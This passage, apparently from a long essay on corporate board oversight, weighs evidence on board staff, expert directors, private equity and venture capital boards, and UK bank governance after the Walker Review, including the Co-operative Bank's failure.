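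Directors worry about losing managers' trust. Gabrielle Sulzberger, who sat on several public company boards, told the Gilson and Gordon conference that working closely with senior managers was a large part of being an effective director. Gilson observed that a chief executive with news for the board can call its lead director, the independent director who speaks for the others. If she writes a memo instead, it goes through the general counsel's office and reaches the board later and much more guarded. A board staff that demanded everything in writing could replace these calls with useless memos. The staff could avoid some of this by asking managers for records and leaving the conversations to the directors.

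### What happened at companies with busy monitors

The opponents' best-known evidence comes from *The costs of intense board monitoring*, in which Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied large, medium and small US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1998 to 2006. They counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, compensation and nominating committees.

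These boards did monitor better. Faleye and colleagues found that they were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results and less likely to overpay her. Their companies' accounts also relied less on discretionary accruals, which are estimates that managers can use to move profits between years.

But the same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They spent less on research and development, and their patents were of lower quality. Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive will take risks on new products only if she believes the board will support her when some fail. Closely monitored companies also had a lower Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. The losses were larger at companies that needed more advice from their directors. Many of those companies are probably complex businesses, where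 Gilson and Gordon most want Board 3.0.

However, the measure counts only committee seats. A board with eight independent directors qualifies if five of them sit on both the audit and compensation committees, even if none of the five has ever visited a plant or questioned a figure. *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 48% of S&P 1500 companies had such a board in 2000, 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011. The study therefore compares two ordinary kinds of part-time board, neither of which typically had a staff.

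Directors with several committee seats may have had no time left to give advice. In a random sample of 40 S&P 500 companies, the three committees held a combined average of 12 meetings in 2000 and 19 in 2011. If workload was the problem, a staff would help by taking over much of the checking. But the results also fit another explanation, that chief executives avoided risky projects because they saw their directors as critics, and a staff would probably make that worse. Companies already in trouble may also have given their independent directors more committee work, in which case some of the poor performance came before the monitoring.

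Even if monitoring did cause the losses in deals, research and market value, some boards might accept them in return for gains that included more honest accounts. Directors concerned only with the share price should refuse that trade-off, but those worried mainly about listeria contamination might accept it, although the study did not measure safety.

### Leaving the thinking to the expert

A well-informed director helps the board less if her colleagues stop asking questions. Shapira and Nili's interviews with people who choose directors suggest that this is a real danger when boards recruit a director for knowledge of one subject, most often cybersecurity. Several interviewees worried, without prompting, that once a specialist joins, the other directors learn less about her subject and become less willing to question her. One said, "I don't think you can let that director drive the conversation."

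Specialists may also contribute less to discussions outside their specialty. A search consultant described a client who admired a new director's ideas about marketing but wished he would speak up more when the board went over the accounts. Interviews like these can't show how often such problems occur, or whether the boards would have done better without their specialists.

Directors also defer to advisers. Shapira and Nili cite the mining company Southern Peru, which was considering a deal involving its largest shareholder. A court found that the company's directors had blindly accepted "inscrutable" analyses from Goldman Sachs, their financial adviser. At Enron, the financial expertise of some directors may have encouraged the other directors to rely on them.

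Directors presented as specialists may not know much about their subject. Shapira and Nili counted 25 directors credited with cybersecurity expertise in company filings in 2016 and 723 in 2022. Of the 570 added after 2019, only 199 were new directors. Another 348 were added because their companies had started listing cybersecurity among directors' skills, and the other 23 were at companies that already listed the skill but had not previously credited them with it. Fewer than 40% of the directors credited with cybersecurity expertise mentioned the subject in their biographies.

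Shapira and Nili argue that directors are more likely to put too much trust in a fellow director than in an executive or an outside consultant. They are answering the argument that directors who don't defer to a specialist will defer to managers instead, which is worse. If they are right, the objection about deferring to specialists is most serious for Board 3.0 and for Pozen's expert directors, because those experts would sit on the board and vote. Employees who brief the whole board would have less authority over it. The food manufacturer's directors could also read the staff's memo on hygiene alongside the managers' written reply, and would have to decide which to believe.

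Todd Henderson also objects, according to the University of Chicago Law School, that training and certifying professional directors still relies on individuals, none of whom can know every subject. The board service provider he proposes would give directors expert colleagues to consult, but Southern Peru's directors had Goldman Sachs to advise them and still did not question its work.

### Staff and directors who come to side with managers

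At the Gilson and Gordon conference, Gordon himself asked whether a director who knows a company thoroughly might become too committed to its managers and strategy to judge them. Rock answered that when the investor Warren Buffett buys even 10% or 15% of a company and joins its board, people may worry that he will meddle, but nobody expects the managers to win him over. Fraidin said his detailed knowledge of one company had allowed him to get its chief executive replaced.

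Large shareholdings would give Board 3.0's new directors some of Buffett's independence, at least on questions that affect the share price. A board's employees would earn salaries instead, so they would not gain this independence. An analyst who had spent eight years in the food manufacturer's head office might eat lunch with the finance team, need the head of operations to return her calls, and hope to run a plant one day. Her reports could become gentler without her ever writing anything false.

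A separate budget would solve part of this problem. If the outside directors set it for several years at a time, the chief financial officer could not punish the staff by cutting it. But managers could still befriend the staff or offer them jobs. Fixed terms would limit these friendships, but they would also make staff think more about their next jobs. The company would therefore need to bar former board staff from joining its management for a few years.

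Fixed terms would also reduce the institutional memory that makes a permanent staff useful, though staggering the terms would limit the loss. If five employees each serve five years and one leaves every year, the longest-serving employee always has at least four years' experience on the staff.

Rotating staff is easiest within one company. An analyst who has spent two years on the plants could move to finance, and a colleague could take over reviewing plant hygiene. Moving staff between companies would do more to prevent friendships, but the staff would need an employer that served several boards, such as the institutional investors' clearinghouse or a board service provider. Companies would also not want their secrets to reach a competitor. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these rules keeps a board's staff independent.

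A professional director needs the income from her board seats, so her independence depends mostly on who can take them away. Hired consultants have a similar reason to please whoever might hire them again.

Part-time directors can grow close to managers too. Sulzberger noted that public company directors typically serve for at least five years and sometimes ten, while a private equity director's staying more than three or four years may be a sign that something has gone wrong. She thought the longer terms aligned public company directors better with both managers and long-term shareholders. But a part-time director who spends ten years alongside the same managers could also become reluctant to challenge them, and would know much less about the company than a full-time analyst.

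### What the remedies would cost

Board 3.0 would cost more than a board staff of five, which would cost $1.25 million a year. Ten analysts paid $250,000 a year each, plus two new directors who each receive $5 million in stock over four years, would cost $5 million a year.

These sums are small compared with the losses from well-known failures of oversight. The table shows how much each arrangement would have to reduce the yearly chance of a loss to pay for itself.

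| Arrangement | Yearly cost | To prevent a $237 million loss (Boeing's settlement) | To prevent a $6.2 billion loss (London Whale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board staff of five | $1.25 million | 1 in 190 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Board 3.0 with ten analysts and two directors | $5 million | 1 in 47 | About 1 in 1,240 |

A reduction of 1 in 5,000 may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because these are famous disasters that stand out in hindsight. JPMorgan already employed far more than five people to manage its risks when it lost the $6.2 billion, and a few more might not have noticed the trades. Most companies could never lose that much. For a company that earns $15 million a year, a staff of five would cost about 8% of profits, and one part-time analyst or an occasional adviser would make more sense. A staff able to test AI models would cost much more, because testers need scarce skills and computing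 power.

The cost of salaries doesn't include the time managers would spend dealing with the board. The law professor Adam Badawi has studied what he calls influence costs, which arise when employees lobby decision-makers. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he argues that these costs would rise very quickly if the law made boards govern more actively, and that courts would have trouble seeing them. If Board 3.0's strategy committee strongly influenced which of the food manufacturer's twelve plants received new equipment, all twelve plant managers would have reason to lobby it. A staff that only checked test results would attract less lobbying because persuasion can't change a laboratory result, though managers might argue about how to describe it.

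Badawi's argument also explains why boards pay for outside advice. Employees know the company best but have a stake in what the board decides, so directors may prefer an adviser who knows less but has no stake. This supports hiring advisers for large decisions, such as acquisitions. It is less useful for routine oversight, as BP's experience with drilling suggests.

Closer scrutiny might also put off good chief executives. Murphy doubted that many would enjoy both the public attention of a stock market listing and the scrutiny they would get from a private equity board. A company might have to pay more to recruit one, though a candidate's refusal to take the job because directors could check her figures could also be a useful warning.

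In *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors* (1978), Lewis Solomon studied Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which had added outside directors and board committees under court orders. He concluded that making managers accountable was too complex a problem for board reform to solve, and that new methods were needed. If he was right, all four remedies would fail. Later experience with the monitoring board has largely borne out his doubts about the reforms he studied, but those reforms mainly changed who sat on the board and how it divided its work. His study leaves open whether directors with better information and stronger motives would do better, and private equity and venture capital offer some evidence on that question.

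## Do informed and motivated boards do better? Private equity and venture capital

Board 3.0 copies the boards of private equity-owned companies, whose directors Gilson and Gordon describe as "thickly informed," "heavily resourced," and "intensely interested." If those qualities make the companies do better, listed companies might gain by copying such boards. But a private equity firm changes much more than the board when it buys a company, and any of the other changes could explain better results. It usually makes a leveraged buyout, paying mostly with borrowed money that the company then has to repay. It also gives the managers a large shareholding and often takes the company off the stock market.

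### How a private equity board works

Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner (2008), in *Private Equity vs PLC Boards in the U.K.*, interviewed 20 chairmen and chief executives who had served on the boards of both listed and private equity companies. They said an outside director spent 54 days a year on a private equity company and 19 on a listed one. Formal meetings took about 16 days at either kind of company. Nearly all the extra time went on visiting sites, phoning managers and meeting them informally, which took 37 days at private equity companies and about three at listed ones. A director who spends that much time on visits and calls could hear about the food manufacturer's dirty plant before anyone averages its results with those of the other eleven.

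Private equity directors also start out knowing more, because their firm investigates a company closely before buying it. Of the people interviewed, 90% thought highly of their introduction to a private equity company, compared with a third for a listed one. At meetings, private equity directors follow a few performance measures, especially cash, and examine one or two parts of the business in detail. At ten large listed companies that Acharya and colleagues studied separately, formal presentations typically took up more than half of each meeting.

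The table compares private equity boards with those of the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London stock market. The figures for size, time and directors' shares come from Acharya and colleagues. The figure for the private equity firms' shareholding comes from Cornelli and Karakaş (2022), *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, and the level of debt from Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*.

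| | Private equity company | FTSE 100 company | Would Board 3.0 copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 7 or 8 | 11.4 on average | No, it adds directors |
| Days a year per outside director | 54 | 25 | Probably, for the new directors |
| Analysts for directors | Yes, at the private equity firm | Usually none | Yes, inside the company |
| Shares | Private equity firm owns 90% to 100% | Average outside director owns 0.01% | Only partly, through stock awards |
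| Debt | 60% to 90% of the purchase price | Usually much less | No |
| Who can replace the chief executive | The owner, whenever it likes | A majority of the board | No |

The difference in board size partly reflects company size. Cornelli and Karakaş followed the same British companies through their buyouts and found that the average board had only 6.5 directors beforehand and shrank by just one. Board membership changed more. Directors from private equity firms took a third of the seats, while the share held by other outside directors fell from more than 40% to less than 20%.

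The people Acharya and colleagues interviewed rated private equity boards 4.6 out of 5 for overall effectiveness and listed boards 3.5. The gap was widest for overseeing the company's performance, at 4.8 against 3.1. Listed boards did better on audit, compliance and risk, the category closest to hygiene or the safety of an AI model, scoring 4.2 against 3.8. Even there, the interviewees thought private equity directors understood the risks of running the business more deeply and just paid less attention to procedure.

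These are the opinions of 20 people, and two of the three researchers worked for firms that advise companies or their boards. The interviewees disagreed on how much of the difference came from ownership. About a third called ownership critical to a board's effectiveness, a third called it important, and the rest thought it only somewhat helpful.

### The boards investors leave behind

Robert Gertner and Steven Kaplan tried to infer good board design from what investors choose. Their unpublished 1996 paper, *The Value-Maximizing Board*, examined companies that had returned to the stock market after a buyout. An investor about to sell shares to the public has a strong incentive to set up a board that makes those shares more valuable. Cornelli and Karakaş report that these companies had smaller boards than other listed companies of similar size in the same industry. The companies were listed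 again by then, so the difference is not simply that private companies need fewer directors.

This is evidence about what sophisticated investors believe, but they could be wrong. The companies were also unusual. According to Kaplan and Strömberg, only 14% of private equity firms' exits from their investments are stock market listings, and the companies they list are probably among their more successful ones.

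Good companies may also have small boards for reasons unrelated to oversight. In *Determinants of the Size and Structure of Corporate Boards*, Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2008) followed 82 American companies that survived from 1935 to 2000. Larger companies had larger boards, while companies with better growth prospects had smaller ones. In 2007, for example, the manufacturer Honeywell had 12 directors and the faster-growing biotechnology company Genentech had seven, although Genentech was worth more. Once Lehn and colleagues accounted for such differences, they found no reliable link between a company's performance and either the size of its board or the share of insiders on it. Gertner and Kaplan's comparison accounted for size and industry, but companies that had recently been through a buyout may still have had different prospects from the companies they were compared with.

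### How much of the return comes from better management

Masulis and Thomas argue that better governance is a major reason for private equity's success. To test this, researchers have to remove the parts of an investor's return that come from debt and rising markets. If a firm buys a company for $100 million using $70 million of debt, and the company's value rises by 20%, the firm makes $20 million on its own $30 million. That is a 67% return before interest, even if the directors did nothing to improve the company.

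Acharya and colleagues break down the average return on 66 British deals by 12 leading private equity firms. It was 35.6% a year before fees. The rise in the stock market accounted for 9.2 percentage points, the performance of the companies' industries for another 1.9, and the effect of debt on those two for 5.0. The companies also outperformed their industries, which added 9.0 points, and debt added another 10.5 by magnifying that outperformance.

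The researchers attribute 74% of the return above the market to outperformance, but this includes 10.5 points that came from magnifying that outperformance with debt. Without them, the share is 34%, or 9.0 points, which is still substantial. A listed company that improved its board without borrowing more could hope for about that much at most. The 9.0 points reflect everything the new owners did, including bringing in new managers and paying bigger bonuses, and the deals were by some of the best private equity firms.

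Average firms have done less well. A study of 746 American funds from 1985 to 2001, which Acharya and colleagues cite, found that the typical fund earned its investors slightly less than the stock market after fees. The boards may still have improved their companies, because sellers can take much of the gain through higher prices and fund managers through fees. But the finding does show that the design of the board does not guarantee good results.

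Studies of the companies themselves avoid some of these problems. Kaplan and Strömberg report that in American buyouts of listed companies in the 1980s, the ratio of operating income to sales rose by 10% to 20%. Later buyouts of listed companies in the United States and Britain brought much smaller improvements, yet investors still earned high returns. The private equity firms may have been good at buying cheaply and selling at a high price, which would not help a director of a company that is not for sale.

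*Corporate Governance and Value Creation* (Acharya, Gottschalg, Hahn and Kehoe, 2012) studied deals by large private equity firms in Western Europe. It removed the effect of debt from each deal's return, then subtracted the return on similar listed companies. The remaining return was positive on average. Deals led by partners who had been consultants or industry managers did better when the plan was to improve the existing business, while those led by former bankers and accountants did better when the plan relied on buying other companies.

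This is some of the best evidence that a director's knowledge matters, because all these partners worked for firms with large stakes, high debt and full control. It fits Pozen's argument for directors who know the industry. However, the partners were not randomly assigned to deals, so some of a former factory manager's success may come from choosing companies whose factories are easy to improve rather than from overseeing them.

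### Why better-informed boards might dismiss fewer chief executives

Listed companies with more outside directors tend to react more strongly to poor profits. Researchers have often treated dismissing the chief executive after a bad year as a sign of a vigilant board, but outside directors may react to profits because they have little other information.

Suppose the food manufacturer closes two plants for six months to replace their machinery, and profits fall by a quarter. A director who sees only the accounts may conclude that the chief executive is failing. A director who has visited the plants may know that the work is on schedule and that the new machines perform well. Because she is better informed, she is less likely to dismiss the chief executive. She would also notice sooner if the machines did not work, even in a year when profits were good.

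Cornelli and Karakaş looked for this pattern in 88 British companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1998 and 2003, matching each with a company of similar size in the same industry that stayed listed. The new owners made changes quickly at first, and 46 of the 88 companies replaced their chief executive during the buyout. After that, the owners were more patient than listed boards. Chief executive turnover fell from 14.5% a year before the buyout to 9.2% afterward, compared with 14.4% at the matched companies over the later period.

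Private equity firms have a reputation for ruthlessness, partly because some figures combine chief executives replaced soon after a buyout with those replaced later. Kaplan and Strömberg cite a British study in which a third of companies replaced their chief executive within 100 days and two-thirds did so within four years. If the two-thirds includes the first third, about 9% of the companies replaced their chief executive each year after the first 100 days, which is close to the rate Cornelli and Karakaş found.

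The companies with the most private equity directors changed chief executives least often, after adjusting for how troubled each company was. The adjustment is needed because private equity firms send more of their own people to difficult cases, where the chief executive is more likely to leave anyway. Cornelli and Karakaş therefore used the share of outside directors before the buyout to estimate how many directors a private equity firm would send. They reasoned that complicated businesses have more outside directors and need more attention from a new owner. A business is about as complicated after a buyout as before, so its complexity should not by itself alter how often the chief executive changes.

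The reasoning has a weak point. If outside directors had been dismissing chief executives over poor profits, companies with many outside directors would have had high chief executive turnover before the buyout. Turnover would have fallen once those directors left, whether the private equity firm sent one person or four.

Two other results support the idea that the new directors knew more. At companies that had changed their chief executive during the buyout, later dismissals depended less on the previous year's profit margin than at matched listed companies, and the link was weakest where private equity directors held many seats. Companies with more of these directors also tended to improve their profits more, although usable figures existed for only 57 to 67 companies, depending on the measure. A board that was merely friendly with its chief executive would also dismiss her less often, but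 the company's profits would be less likely to rise.

Information may not be the only reason the directors were patient. Their firm owned nearly all the shares and could wait several years before selling them. A listed company's directors may understand a refit well and still be afraid to continue it when the share price falls. Gilson and Gordon hope that analysts would give directors the confidence to resist that pressure, but none of the 88 companies faced it after its buyout.

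### What a direct flight changed

Venture capital firms usually take a minority stake in a young company and a seat on its board. The companies they invest in often do well, but that may only be because the investors choose promising companies. Ideally, a researcher would test whether the investors' attention makes a difference by changing only how often they visit.

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, uses new airline routes to separate the effect of monitoring from the investor's choice of company. One example is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City with an investor near Boston. Until 1988 the quickest flight between the two cities stopped in Chicago. Then Delta introduced a direct flight, which made visiting Anesta much easier. The investor had already bought its shares in Anesta and agreed its rights, so the new flight could not have affected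 its choice of company.

Among 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006, the researchers found 1,131 pairs of investor and company for which a new airline route shortened the journey. The new routes saved an average of 126 minutes per round trip, which could let a visitor get home the same day. The researchers compared how each company changed after its new route with how companies that had no new route at the time changed. They also controlled for anything that affected all companies in the same city in a given year, because a booming city might attract both inventors and airlines.

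After a new route opened, companies applied for 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations from later patents, a common measure of its importance. The chance that a company would go public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point. Most of the improvement came one to two years after the flights started, and there was no sign of it before then. The improvement came mainly from routes that helped the lead investor, who usually does most of the oversight. The results held when Bernstein and colleagues counted only routes that resulted from an airline merger or a new hub, which airlines would not arrange for one small company.

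The researchers could not observe investors' visits to companies, so they surveyed venture capital investors. Of the 306 who replied, 83% agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often, and 80% agreed that such flights help investors understand a company's main problems. Only about one in seven of those contacted replied, and investors may not predict their own behavior well. But ordinary passenger traffic between two cities rose by about 15% when a new route opened, so investors probably used the new flights too.

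This is the strongest evidence in favor of giving directors more contact with the company. Results improved when investors could visit more easily, even though their shares, legal powers and financial motives stayed the same. The gains were small (a company that would have filed 100 patents filed about 103), but they came from saving the investor only two hours on a trip.

It is less clear what the investors did during their visits. They may have checked managers' claims, or they may have introduced managers to customers and helped them hire engineers. A staff that inspects hygiene records would help with checking, but not with finding customers or hiring. Managers also had strong reason to listen to the investors, who owned part of the company and might decide whether it got more money. The study shows that visits by such people help, but managers might be less receptive to a salaried analyst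 who visits on behalf of ten part-time directors.

### Deaths in nursing homes and injuries at work

Investors care about profits, patents and share sales. A board that is good at increasing these might make a company safer, or it might save money by making the company more dangerous, and two careful American studies found one case of each.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta studied nursing homes that private equity firms had bought. A home might attract healthier or sicker patients after a sale, so they could not simply compare death rates. They used the fact that people tend to choose a home nearby. Whether a private equity firm owns the nearest home affects where a patient goes, but it should have little to do with how ill she is.

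They estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised short-stay patients' risk of dying within about three months by 11%. If 100 out of 1,000 such patients would die at other homes, 111 would die at these. The homes also cut nursing staff and met fewer care standards.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) that injury rates fell by roughly 11% to 15% after buyouts of listed companies and stayed lower. Rates did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. The study used injury records from individual workplaces and compared those that went through a buyout with similar ones that did not.

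The owners in both studies wanted to raise the value of their companies. This led to fewer injuries in one study and fewer nurses in the other, most likely because of who pays for the harm. An employer bears much of the cost of an injury through insurance, lost work and training a replacement, so a safer factory is worth more to the next buyer. A nursing home saves money as soon as it employs fewer nurses. Its patients are often too ill to judge their care or move elsewhere, and public insurance pays much of the bill.

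The injury study found an improvement only after buyouts of listed companies. Private equity firms bring their own directors to private companies too, so if those directors were the main reason for the improvement, injuries should have fallen after both kinds of buyout. Relief from the stock market's demand for steady profits fits the results better, since only the listed companies had been under that pressure. But some of the private companies may already have had attentive owners, so a better board could still be part of the explanation.

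Neither study shows what directors knew. The nursing homes' directors may have had excellent staffing figures and even used them to decide where to cut. If so, information capture was not the problem, and more board staff would not have solved it. The food manufacturer's directors could face the same temptation if contamination made a few customers ill each year but nobody could trace it to the company. An AI developer's directors could face it too if they held a lot of the company's stock and the harm fell on outsiders.

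### Separating information from ownership

When a private equity firm's analyst questions a plant manager, the analyst represents the owner. The manager knows that she could lose her job for giving a false answer, and that a good year could make her shares valuable. An analyst at a listed company who asked the same question might get only a promise to look into it. The value of information may therefore depend on the power of whoever asks for it, so adding up separate effects for staff, shares and control could be misleading even if somebody measured each one.

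Les Brun, who has experience of both private equity and listed boards, said at the 2021 conference on Board 3.0 that when a company is in trouble, directors who own a large part of it "basically end up telling managements what to do." According to the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance, he thought directors of listed companies rarely get that opportunity and have to educate themselves about the company instead. He also thought they could demand more resources to do this, though few seem to have tried.

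The effect of debt is also hard to separate from the effect of the board. Managers who must make large, regular interest payments have less money to waste, however closely the board oversees them. Cotter and Peck, in *The Structure of Debt and Active Equity Investors*, found that when buyout specialists held most of a company's shares, the deal tended to use less short-term debt and less senior debt, the kind a company must repay first. Boards in these deals were also smaller, and the specialists held more of the seats. The specialists may have relied on their own oversight where other investors relied on the pressure of debt. If so, comparing companies with strong and weak boards also means comparing companies with different kinds of debt.

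Clarkson, Pathan and Tellam compared 43 listed Australian companies that became private equity targets with 182 other takeover targets, and found that the private equity targets already had larger boards and weaker governance. Replacing a poor board may do a lot of good, but a company whose board already works fairly well should expect less from the same change.

Private equity buyouts also change managers' pay. In 43 American buyouts studied by Kaplan and Strömberg, the typical chief executive received 5.4% of the shares and the management team as a whole received 16%. At a company worth $1 billion after paying its debts, the chief executive's shares would be worth $54 million. With that much at stake, she might welcome a director who helps her find problems. This could explain why Acharya and colleagues' interviewees described managers at private equity companies as open with their boards,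 whereas managers in Adams and Ferreira's model hide things from a demanding board. Board 3.0 would not necessarily change managers' pay.

The flight study avoids most of these difficulties because a new route did not change anyone's shares, debts or powers. It is fairly good evidence that owners who already have influence achieve more when they see more of a company. No study of private equity or venture capital tests whether directors without a large stake would achieve anything similar, because directors in these industries nearly always work for someone who has one.

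### A trial of staff without a new owner

An experiment at ordinary listed companies could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign willing companies to four groups. In one group, the outside directors would get a staff of five with access to the company's records. In another, they would get large stock awards that they could not sell for several years. The third group would get both, and the fourth would get neither. Each company would keep its existing shareholders, debts, executives and number of directors, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the staff or the stock.

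The hardest choice is what to measure. Disasters matter most but are too rare to be a practical measure. If 10% of companies had a serious failure each year and a board staff cut this to 8%, researchers would need to follow about 640 companies with a staff and 640 without one for five years to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

It would be easier to measure what directors know. An outside inspector could go through each company's records and plants, pick one serious problem, and ask the directors about it the same day, before telling them what she had found. If directors without a staff already knew about the problem at 30% of companies, and directors with a staff at 50%, about 180 companies, or 45 in each group, would probably be enough to detect the difference. The inspector could return a year later to check whether each company had fixed its problem. This would show whether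 directors with stock acted on warnings even when doing so was expensive, or only when it was profitable.

Nobody appears to have run such a trial, and few companies would volunteer for it. A rule could provide a substitute, much as the airlines did. If a stock exchange or regulator required board staff only at companies above a certain size, researchers could compare companies just above that size with those just below it, which would be alike in almost every other way.

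## Does more time make directors better overseers? Bank boards after the Walker Review

Outside directors of private equity companies spend far more time on each company, but they also represent an owner who can dismiss the managers. British banks offer a test closer to an ordinary board, because after the 2008 financial crisis their outside directors came under pressure to work longer hours without gaining large shareholdings or a private equity firm's analysts.

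In February 2009 the Prime Minister asked Sir David Walker, a banker, to review the governance of British banks, several of which had needed rescuing. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities*, Walker (2009) noted that banks in the same markets and under the same regulator had fared very differently. He thought only differences in how they were run could fully explain this.

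Walker blamed directors' behavior more than the way banks organized their boards. A board should challenge executives' major proposals before deciding on them, and many boards had not. Some directors did not understand a complicated business well enough to ask questions about it. Others kept quiet because objecting seemed disloyal, and their colleagues took silence for agreement. Large boards made this worse. The median listed British bank had 16 directors in 2007/08, while the average FTSE 100 board had shrunk to 10.

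More financial experience on bank boards would not have been enough. Several of the banks that got into serious trouble already had directors with plenty of it, and Walker suspected that their presence had reassured the other directors too much. Shapira and Nili's interviewees later described the same danger with cybersecurity specialists.

Lack of time was therefore only one of several faults. Outside directors of large British banks normally gave about 25 days a year. Walker thought they needed more time to do extra committee work on risk and to see for themselves how the business operated.

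### More days, but no full-time directors

Walker recommended that several of a major bank's outside directors commit at least 30 to 36 days a year, and that the bank put this in their letters of appointment. Critics of his July 2009 draft had said this minimum would exclude working chief executives and people living abroad. His final version let a bank appoint such people for fewer days, as long as their letters stated the agreed number.

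The increase was modest. At eight hours a day, 36 days is 288 hours, well short of the 400 or so that Pozen wanted. It is about what directors of ordinary American companies now spend, according to surveys. If six outside directors each went from 25 days to 33, the bank would gain 48 days a year, or about a fifth of one full-time employee's time.

Walker said the chair should commit much more time, about two-thirds of their working time or roughly 150 days a year. In an emergency, the bank would come before all the chair's other business. Chairs of smaller or simpler banks could spend less time. The job would remain non-executive, but chairs who had to work longer would earn a higher fee.

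The International Underwriting Association warned Walker that a chair who spent two-thirds of their time at a company might start to act almost like an executive. Walker had a similar worry about full-time outside directors. He rejected a suggestion that banks appoint one or more of them, because their constant presence could make it harder for executives to carry out the agreed strategy. It is not obvious why a chair working two-thirds of the time would be much less disruptive. The best answer is probably that every board needs someone to set its agenda and make sure directors get proper information, while a full-time outside director would have no comparable job.

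Walker also wanted every bank board to provide "dedicated support" for outside directors who needed advice beyond the normal board papers. He left the details to each board but thought a team under the company secretary would be practical. He told worried respondents that he was not demanding a rival office. Such a team would be weaker than Nili and Kastiel's board suite because it would answer to the secretary instead of the directors.

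His recommendation on outside advice was weaker still. The board's risk committee should be "attentive to the potential added value from seeking external input." An adviser might, for example, check whether the bank's stress tests, which estimate its losses in an extreme event such as a market crash, covered enough unlikely disasters. But the committee would decide whether to hire anyone. Walker expected that the best advice would often come from the bank's own risk department, provided it was independent of the executives.

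Walker therefore tried to protect the risk department. The chief risk officer, who runs it, would report to the board's risk committee as well as to a senior executive, and nobody could remove her without the board's agreement. Two respondents, Paul Moore and Peter Hamilton, proposed that the risk, compliance and internal audit departments report to a new outside director instead of to executives. This would have given bank boards a large staff almost immediately. Walker thought it was enough that the chief risk officer could take her concerns to the chair of the risk committee.

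### Which recommendations became binding

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the governance code for companies listed in Britain, and those companies must follow its provisions or explain why they have not. The FRC's *2009 Review of the Combined Code* ruled out special provisions for banks and adopted only the recommendations that suited all listed companies, which excluded figures meant for large banks. The 2010 code instead gained a general principle on the time expected of directors, according to *New UK Corporate Governance Code*, and larger companies had to put all their directors up for re-election every year.

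Banks must also obey the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that has supervised their safety since 2013. The PRA's rules require directors to "commit sufficient time" but don't specify how much. At significant banks, a director may hold no more than four non-executive seats, or two if she also has an executive one. This limit, from the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU*, took effect in July 2014. Seats within the same group count as one, and those at charities and similar organizations are exempt.

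The PRA also expects banks to give outside directors "office accommodation and staff support," professional advice where necessary, and unrestricted access to the employees and information they need. Neither of the American rules on board advisers provides for this much access. But these are supervisors' expectations, which vary with the size of the bank, and they do not specify who hires and dismisses the staff.

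Since 2016, regulators have also held senior people at banks personally responsible for particular duties. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains how this applies to chairs, whom the regulator must approve in advance. A chair must ensure that the board meets often enough, challenges executives where appropriate and spends enough time on matters that affect the bank's safety. She must also help directors get the information they need. The regulator can discipline a chair who fails in these duties.

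| Walker's recommendation | What British banks face now |
|---|---|
| Chair gives about two-thirds of working time | No figure, but the chair answers personally for the board giving safety enough time |
| Several outside directors give at least 30 to 36 days a year | No figure, but directors must give "sufficient time," and significant banks must observe the limit on seats |
| Dedicated support for outside directors | The PRA expects staff support |
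| Risk committee considers outside advice | The PRA expects directors to have professional advice where necessary |
| Separate risk committee at the largest banks | Significant banks must have one |

Supervisors can easily check whether a bank has a risk committee or whether a director holds too many board seats, but they have to judge whether she gives enough time. A director with four seats could meet the limit while giving each company the same 25 days as before.

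Bank directors seem to spend more time on the job than other directors. In discussions reported in Tapestry Networks' *Clarifying supervisory expectations for non-executive directors and boards* (2016), directors said a bank board took significantly more time than other corporate boards, and one compared it to serving on two. This doesn't show how much their hours had grown since 2009, or whether they used the extra time to challenge executives. Some of it probably went on regulation. Andrew Bailey, then the PRA's chief executive, told Tapestry Networks that demands on outside directors had risen so far that it was "time to stand back and take stock."

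### The Co-operative Bank's chair

In June 2013 the Co-operative Bank, a small British bank owned by a group of consumer co-operatives, announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, the funds a bank needs to absorb losses. The bank and its owner asked Sir Christopher Kelly to find out why. His report, *Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014), drew on more than 130 interviews and the bank's internal papers.

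Most of the shortfall came from bad commercial loans, a failed computer project and compensation for insurance the bank had mis-sold. Many of the loans came from Britannia, a building society that merged with the bank in August 2009. The directors believed managers had examined Britannia's loans properly, but the check on the riskiest ones had been cursory. The bank allowed for losses of £284 million on a £3.7 billion portfolio, but by June 2013 the losses had reached £802 million.

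When the bank's parent group chose a new chair for the bank in 2010, soon after Walker's final report, it asked the candidates to consult the report for the qualities a bank chair needs. Walker had named the ability to lead a board and substantial experience in finance. According to Kelly, only one of the four candidates, Rodney Baker-Bates, had both. A panel of three of the group's directors unanimously recommended Paul Flowers, a clergyman who had risen through the co-operative's elected committees and had no meaningful banking experience beyond its boards. The group's board and the regulator both approved him, and Baker-Bates and another experienced director became his deputies to make up for his inexperience.

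Flowers apparently gave the job a lot of time. His colleagues rated him highly in a 2010 review, and interviewees told Kelly that he ran meetings well. But the extra time did not make up for his knowing too little about banking to advise the chief executive, challenge him or judge his performance.

The parent group's board had a similar problem. Most of its members had to win elections at three levels and serve on committees at each. Kelly thought this system was unlikely to attract people with much business experience, partly because it took so much time. Walker's critics had made nearly the same point about his 30 to 36 days. Demanding more time can make a board less expert if the people who know the subject best have other jobs. An AI developer that wanted working researchers on its board would face the same trade-off between time and expertise.

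Kelly gave five reasons for the bank board's failure:

- weak executives
- an unsuitable chair
- too few directors with banking experience
- overly formal meetings
- poor information

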